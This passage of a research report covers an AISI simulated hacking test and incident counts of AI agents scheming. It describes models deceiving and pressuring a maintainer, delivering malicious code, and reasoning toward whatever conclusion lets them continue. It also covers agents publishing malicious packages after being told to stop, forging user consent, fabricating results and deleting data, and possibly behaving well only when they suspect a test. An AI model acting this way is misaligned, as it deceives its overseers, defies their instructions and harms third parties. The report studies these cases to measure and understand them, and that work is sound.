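Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the environment's dates were in 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The longer an attack went on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had mostly seen evidence to the contrary. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish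 a task. They admit that their evidence on training is indirect, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this case and three others to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, and a failure of operational security. The matplotlib agent may have reasoned in a similar way when it treated a routine refusal as prejudice, but nobody has published a comparable replay of that attack.

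### Results for newer models

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often eight models would attack an unrelated outsider. The last column shows the main explanation in the models' reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
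| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than the other one, since the model mostly stopped because something blocked it. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further.

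Among Anthropic's models, those released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment can't separate them. If the caution depends on suspecting a test, it would disappear in home use, where an agent usually has no reason to suspect one.

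OpenAI's models got worse with each release, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

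### What carries over to agents at home

AISI's test shows that an agent can start deceiving and pressuring a maintainer in pursuit of a goal that doesn't mention one. The rate, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, isn't an estimate of how likely a home agent is to turn on somebody, because AISI had given a very capable model a hacking task and removed its safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that Anthropic offered the model only by invitation, while the public got a related model, Fable 5, with the filters built in. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking challenges.

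The missing safeguards probably matter less for some kinds of behaviour than for others. A filter against hacking might have stopped the malicious code, but there is no obvious reason it would block an insulting blog post or a stream of unwanted emails. An owner who runs a downloaded model on their own machine may have no company filter.

*Agents of Chaos* resembles home use more closely because it tested the software that many individuals run, with the same kinds of character and memory files. But its researchers were trying to cause failures and needed only one example of each, so they didn't estimate how often failures occur. They also let each agent run any command on its machine and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

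An agent that only answers its owner's texts is much less exposed to this kind of manipulation. But an agent that replies to comments on GitHub or a Wikipedia talk page is also taking messages from strangers, even if its owner never thought of it that way.

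## How many such incidents are known

About half a dozen publicly documented cases fit the definition of an incident reasonably well. They are the flood of messages from Chris Boyd's agent, the pairing codes sent to Michael Gu's girlfriend, Jack Luo's dating profile, Hormold's email to an insurer, the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and the publication of Bryan Jacobs's name. The true number is almost certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

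No organisation counts these cases specifically, partly because the public record of what an agent did rarely includes what its owner had asked for. Existing counts rely on screenshots or news stories and cover a much wider range of AI misbehaviour.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The most relevant count comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The study counts cases of scheming, which it defines as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals", meaning that an AI system hides what it is doing while working towards something its user or developer doesn't want. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to meet only one half of that definition, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong files can qualify.

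They worked in five steps:

1. **Collecting posts.** They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search words ranged from "sandbagging" to "yikes". This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model threw out the posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420.
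3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and rated the evidence from 0 to 9. Its prompt told it to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and to mark down jokes, advertising and behaviour that users had deliberately provoked. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. **Removing duplicates.** Software grouped posts that seemed to describe the same event, followed by a manual check of every group of three or more. This left 698 incidents.
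5. **Reading.** The researchers read the highest-scoring incidents and others of particular interest, and looked into the background of some.

A scheming-related incident is a distinct event with a score of at least 5. A 5 means misbehaviour looks more likely than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more.

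Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70. Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, so it rates posts much as an expert does. But the experts saw the same text and screenshots as the model, so the test can't show whether the posts were true.

Some duplicates remained in the count. The appendix describes five posts about the coding tool Replit, which the researchers counted as five incidents. Two of the posts report the deletion of a company's database, two report a wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be the one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but these remained in a group that had been checked manually. The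 appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for "manual review", so a model may have done some of that checking.

### Why 0.4% is not a failure rate

The ratio of 698 incidents to 183,420 posts, about 0.4%, does not measure the chance that an agent misbehaves. The count includes only posts that a model had already flagged as possibly worrying, so it leaves out agents that worked without trouble. Many posts can also describe the same incident. For example, 112 of them are about Summer Yue's deleted emails, which count as one incident.

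Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out and what share of failures people reported. Suppose agents carried out ten million tasks during those five months, an invented figure. The 698 incidents would then mean a failure rate of 0.007% if people posted about every failure, or 0.7% if they posted about one in a hundred. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have the figures to estimate the rate.

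### The rise from October to March

The trend is more informative than the total because the researchers used the same method throughout the period. They compared its first and last 32 days and checked the growth in incidents against two measures of general discussion on X.

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
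| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If the rise came only from people talking more about misbehaving AI, the three measures should have grown by similar amounts. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for both kinds of discussion, the estimate fell to roughly 27% a month but remained statistically significant. So more discussion explains part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

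These checks don't account for the number of agents in use. OpenClaw became popular partway through the period, so far more people were running agents in the last month than in the first. These users also had more misbehavior to screenshot, because an agent can delete a folder, while a chatbot without tools can only write something objectionable. The researchers list wider use as a possible cause, along with more capable models and changes in how models tend to behave and what people report. Wider use seems likely to explain much of the rise.

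### How many of the examples were public

The researchers have not published a breakdown of the 698 incidents by who owned the agent or whom it affected. Their main table of examples describes 26 cases, most of which affected only the user. In one, an agent running on the model Kimi pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus. In another, a coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, "so you'd stop being angry".

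Only two of the 26 incidents clearly involved an individual's agent acting in public. One is the attack on Shambaugh, the only incident in the study to score 8; none scored 9. The researchers conclude that the agent acted outside its deployer's intentions. This conclusion is probably right, but it relies heavily on an anonymous owner's account.

The other case involved npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download code. An OpenClaw agent proposed making "dummy test packages" for educational purposes, obtained the user's login details, and published malicious packages there. It continued after the user told it to stop. If this account is accurate, this is one of the clearest incidents, because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. But someone caught publishing malicious code has an obvious reason to blame their agent. The evidence is an email exchange with a malware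 expert, which the researchers consider authentic. There is no transcript, so under the study's own scoring rules the post should have scored 0.

A few of the other examples are borderline. One agent lost its Discord access and took over another agent's account to keep posting. That would be a public action if other people used the server, but the table doesn't show who was on it. Another agent wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed the user had written the message.

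Outside the table, the study describes an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund. A stranger asked the agent for a small sum, and it sent about $270,000 worth of the fund's tokens, which crashed the token's price. The stranger had manipulated the agent, which points to a takeover, but the agent also gave away far more than the stranger had requested.

Two of the 26 examples are public incidents. That proportion is no basis for estimating how many of the 698 incidents were public, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate kinds of scheming and did not draw them at random.

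The study could also have missed some of the half-dozen known cases. Gu described the pairing codes on his own website, so the search would have found the case only if someone had also posted a suitable image or chat link on X. Even then, Opus 4.6 would probably have given the post a low score, because no model had misbehaved.

### The count in the summer of 2026

The think tank now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on the observatory's August figures, gives 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August.

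Headlines focused on the near-doubling in July, which followed a quiet June with about five incidents a day. IT之家 gives an average of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count had roughly halved between March and June before rising again, a pattern that a steady increase in misbehaviour would not produce.

It is also unclear when the count of 1,664 begins. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) dates the monitoring from November, and the original study goes back to October 2025. If the total includes the study's 698 incidents, the observatory added 966 between mid-March and 9 August, or about six a day.

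The examples in the August coverage include no obvious public actions by individuals' agents, but two of them show how an agent can fake its user's approval or instructions. In one, an agent inserted a forged user message to simulate consent. In the other, an agent imitated the user's writing style to invent an order to delete a folder of source code. A transcript is normally the best way to check what an owner asked for, but if an agent can forge the owner's messages, an investigator would also need the software's log of where each message came from.

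### How the AI Incident Database records a case

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI that relies largely on published reports. Editors give each event a number and attach the articles about it. *Incident 1373* covers the attack on Shambaugh and has six reports attached: four posts from Shambaugh's blog, an article in The Register, and Ars Technica's retraction notice. The invented quotations in the Ars Technica article have a separate entry, number 1392.

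The entry uses words such as "allegedly" and lists who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, but not all of these details are reliable. It names the social network Moltbook as one of the developers, perhaps because an editor confused it with Moltbot, OpenClaw's earlier name. The summary says that the operator and the model "were not identified", and the owner's name is still unknown. But it leaves out the owner's instructions, even though the attached reports include Shambaugh's post about the owner coming forward. Readers have to open that post to find out whether the agent acted against its owner's intent.

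The AI Incident Database is also much broader than the observatory. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that it gained 148 entries from May through July. Not all of them concern agents, and the incidents did not necessarily happen in those months. A more recent entry concerns a police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports into categories. This makes trends easier to follow, but it can't recover instructions that were left out of the reports.

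Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had only a small fraction of their incidents. They attribute this to its reliance on news outlets, which favour human stories and serious harm over technical mishaps. This may matter less for public actions, because an attack on a named volunteer makes a better news story than a deleted folder, and a reporter can interview the victim and the owner, as Bill Adair interviewed Jacobs. The database is still likely to miss minor incidents, such as a single odd email to someone's dentist.

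News coverage of an incident count can also distort later counts if it is recorded as a new incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from news articles and lists about 18,700 of them. When the press covered the observatory's July figures, the monitor listed that coverage as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

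### Missing cases, false reports and more agents

All these counts miss cases that nobody reports. An owner may not report an incident because they are embarrassed, bound by an employer's confidentiality rules or unaware of what the agent did. The observatory covers only X, where technology professionals are overrepresented. Companies that search their own records find far more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. The episodes involved the companies' own models, and most may have been trivial. But nobody searches the logs of home agents this way, so a similar backlog there could go unnoticed.

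False reports inflate the counts. People can edit screenshots, leave out the prompt that produced the behaviour, or stage an entire conversation for attention. Links to chats on a company's website are harder to fake, but many agents run elsewhere, so their owners can only post screenshots. The scoring prompt filters out obvious jokes and promotions, but a careful fake would probably pass because the researchers don't routinely contact the people who post. Outsiders can more easily confirm that an action happened if it was public, but that doesn't make it easier to confirm who ordered it.

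Publicity can increase both genuine and false reports. The study merged the 112 posts about Yue into one incident, but it couldn't remove her story's effect on other users, who may have become more likely to post their own mishaps. News coverage may have had a similar effect in July. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes a run of news that began that month with an OpenAI system breaking into another company's server, followed by disclosures from Anthropic and Meta. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

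For public actions by individuals' agents, missing cases are probably the bigger problem. Recipients often can't tell that an agent contacted them, and most owners gain nothing by disclosing that their agent did so. Both 698 and 1,664 come from what people chose to post on one website, so neither is an upper limit on the number of incidents.

Judging whether agents are becoming safer also requires knowing how many are in use. The observatory's daily count was about 8% higher in early August than at its March peak. The number of agents in use seems very likely to have grown by more than that, in which case there were fewer reports per agent than in March. This may be because agents were behaving better, or because owners were less surprised by what their agents did and stopped posting about it.
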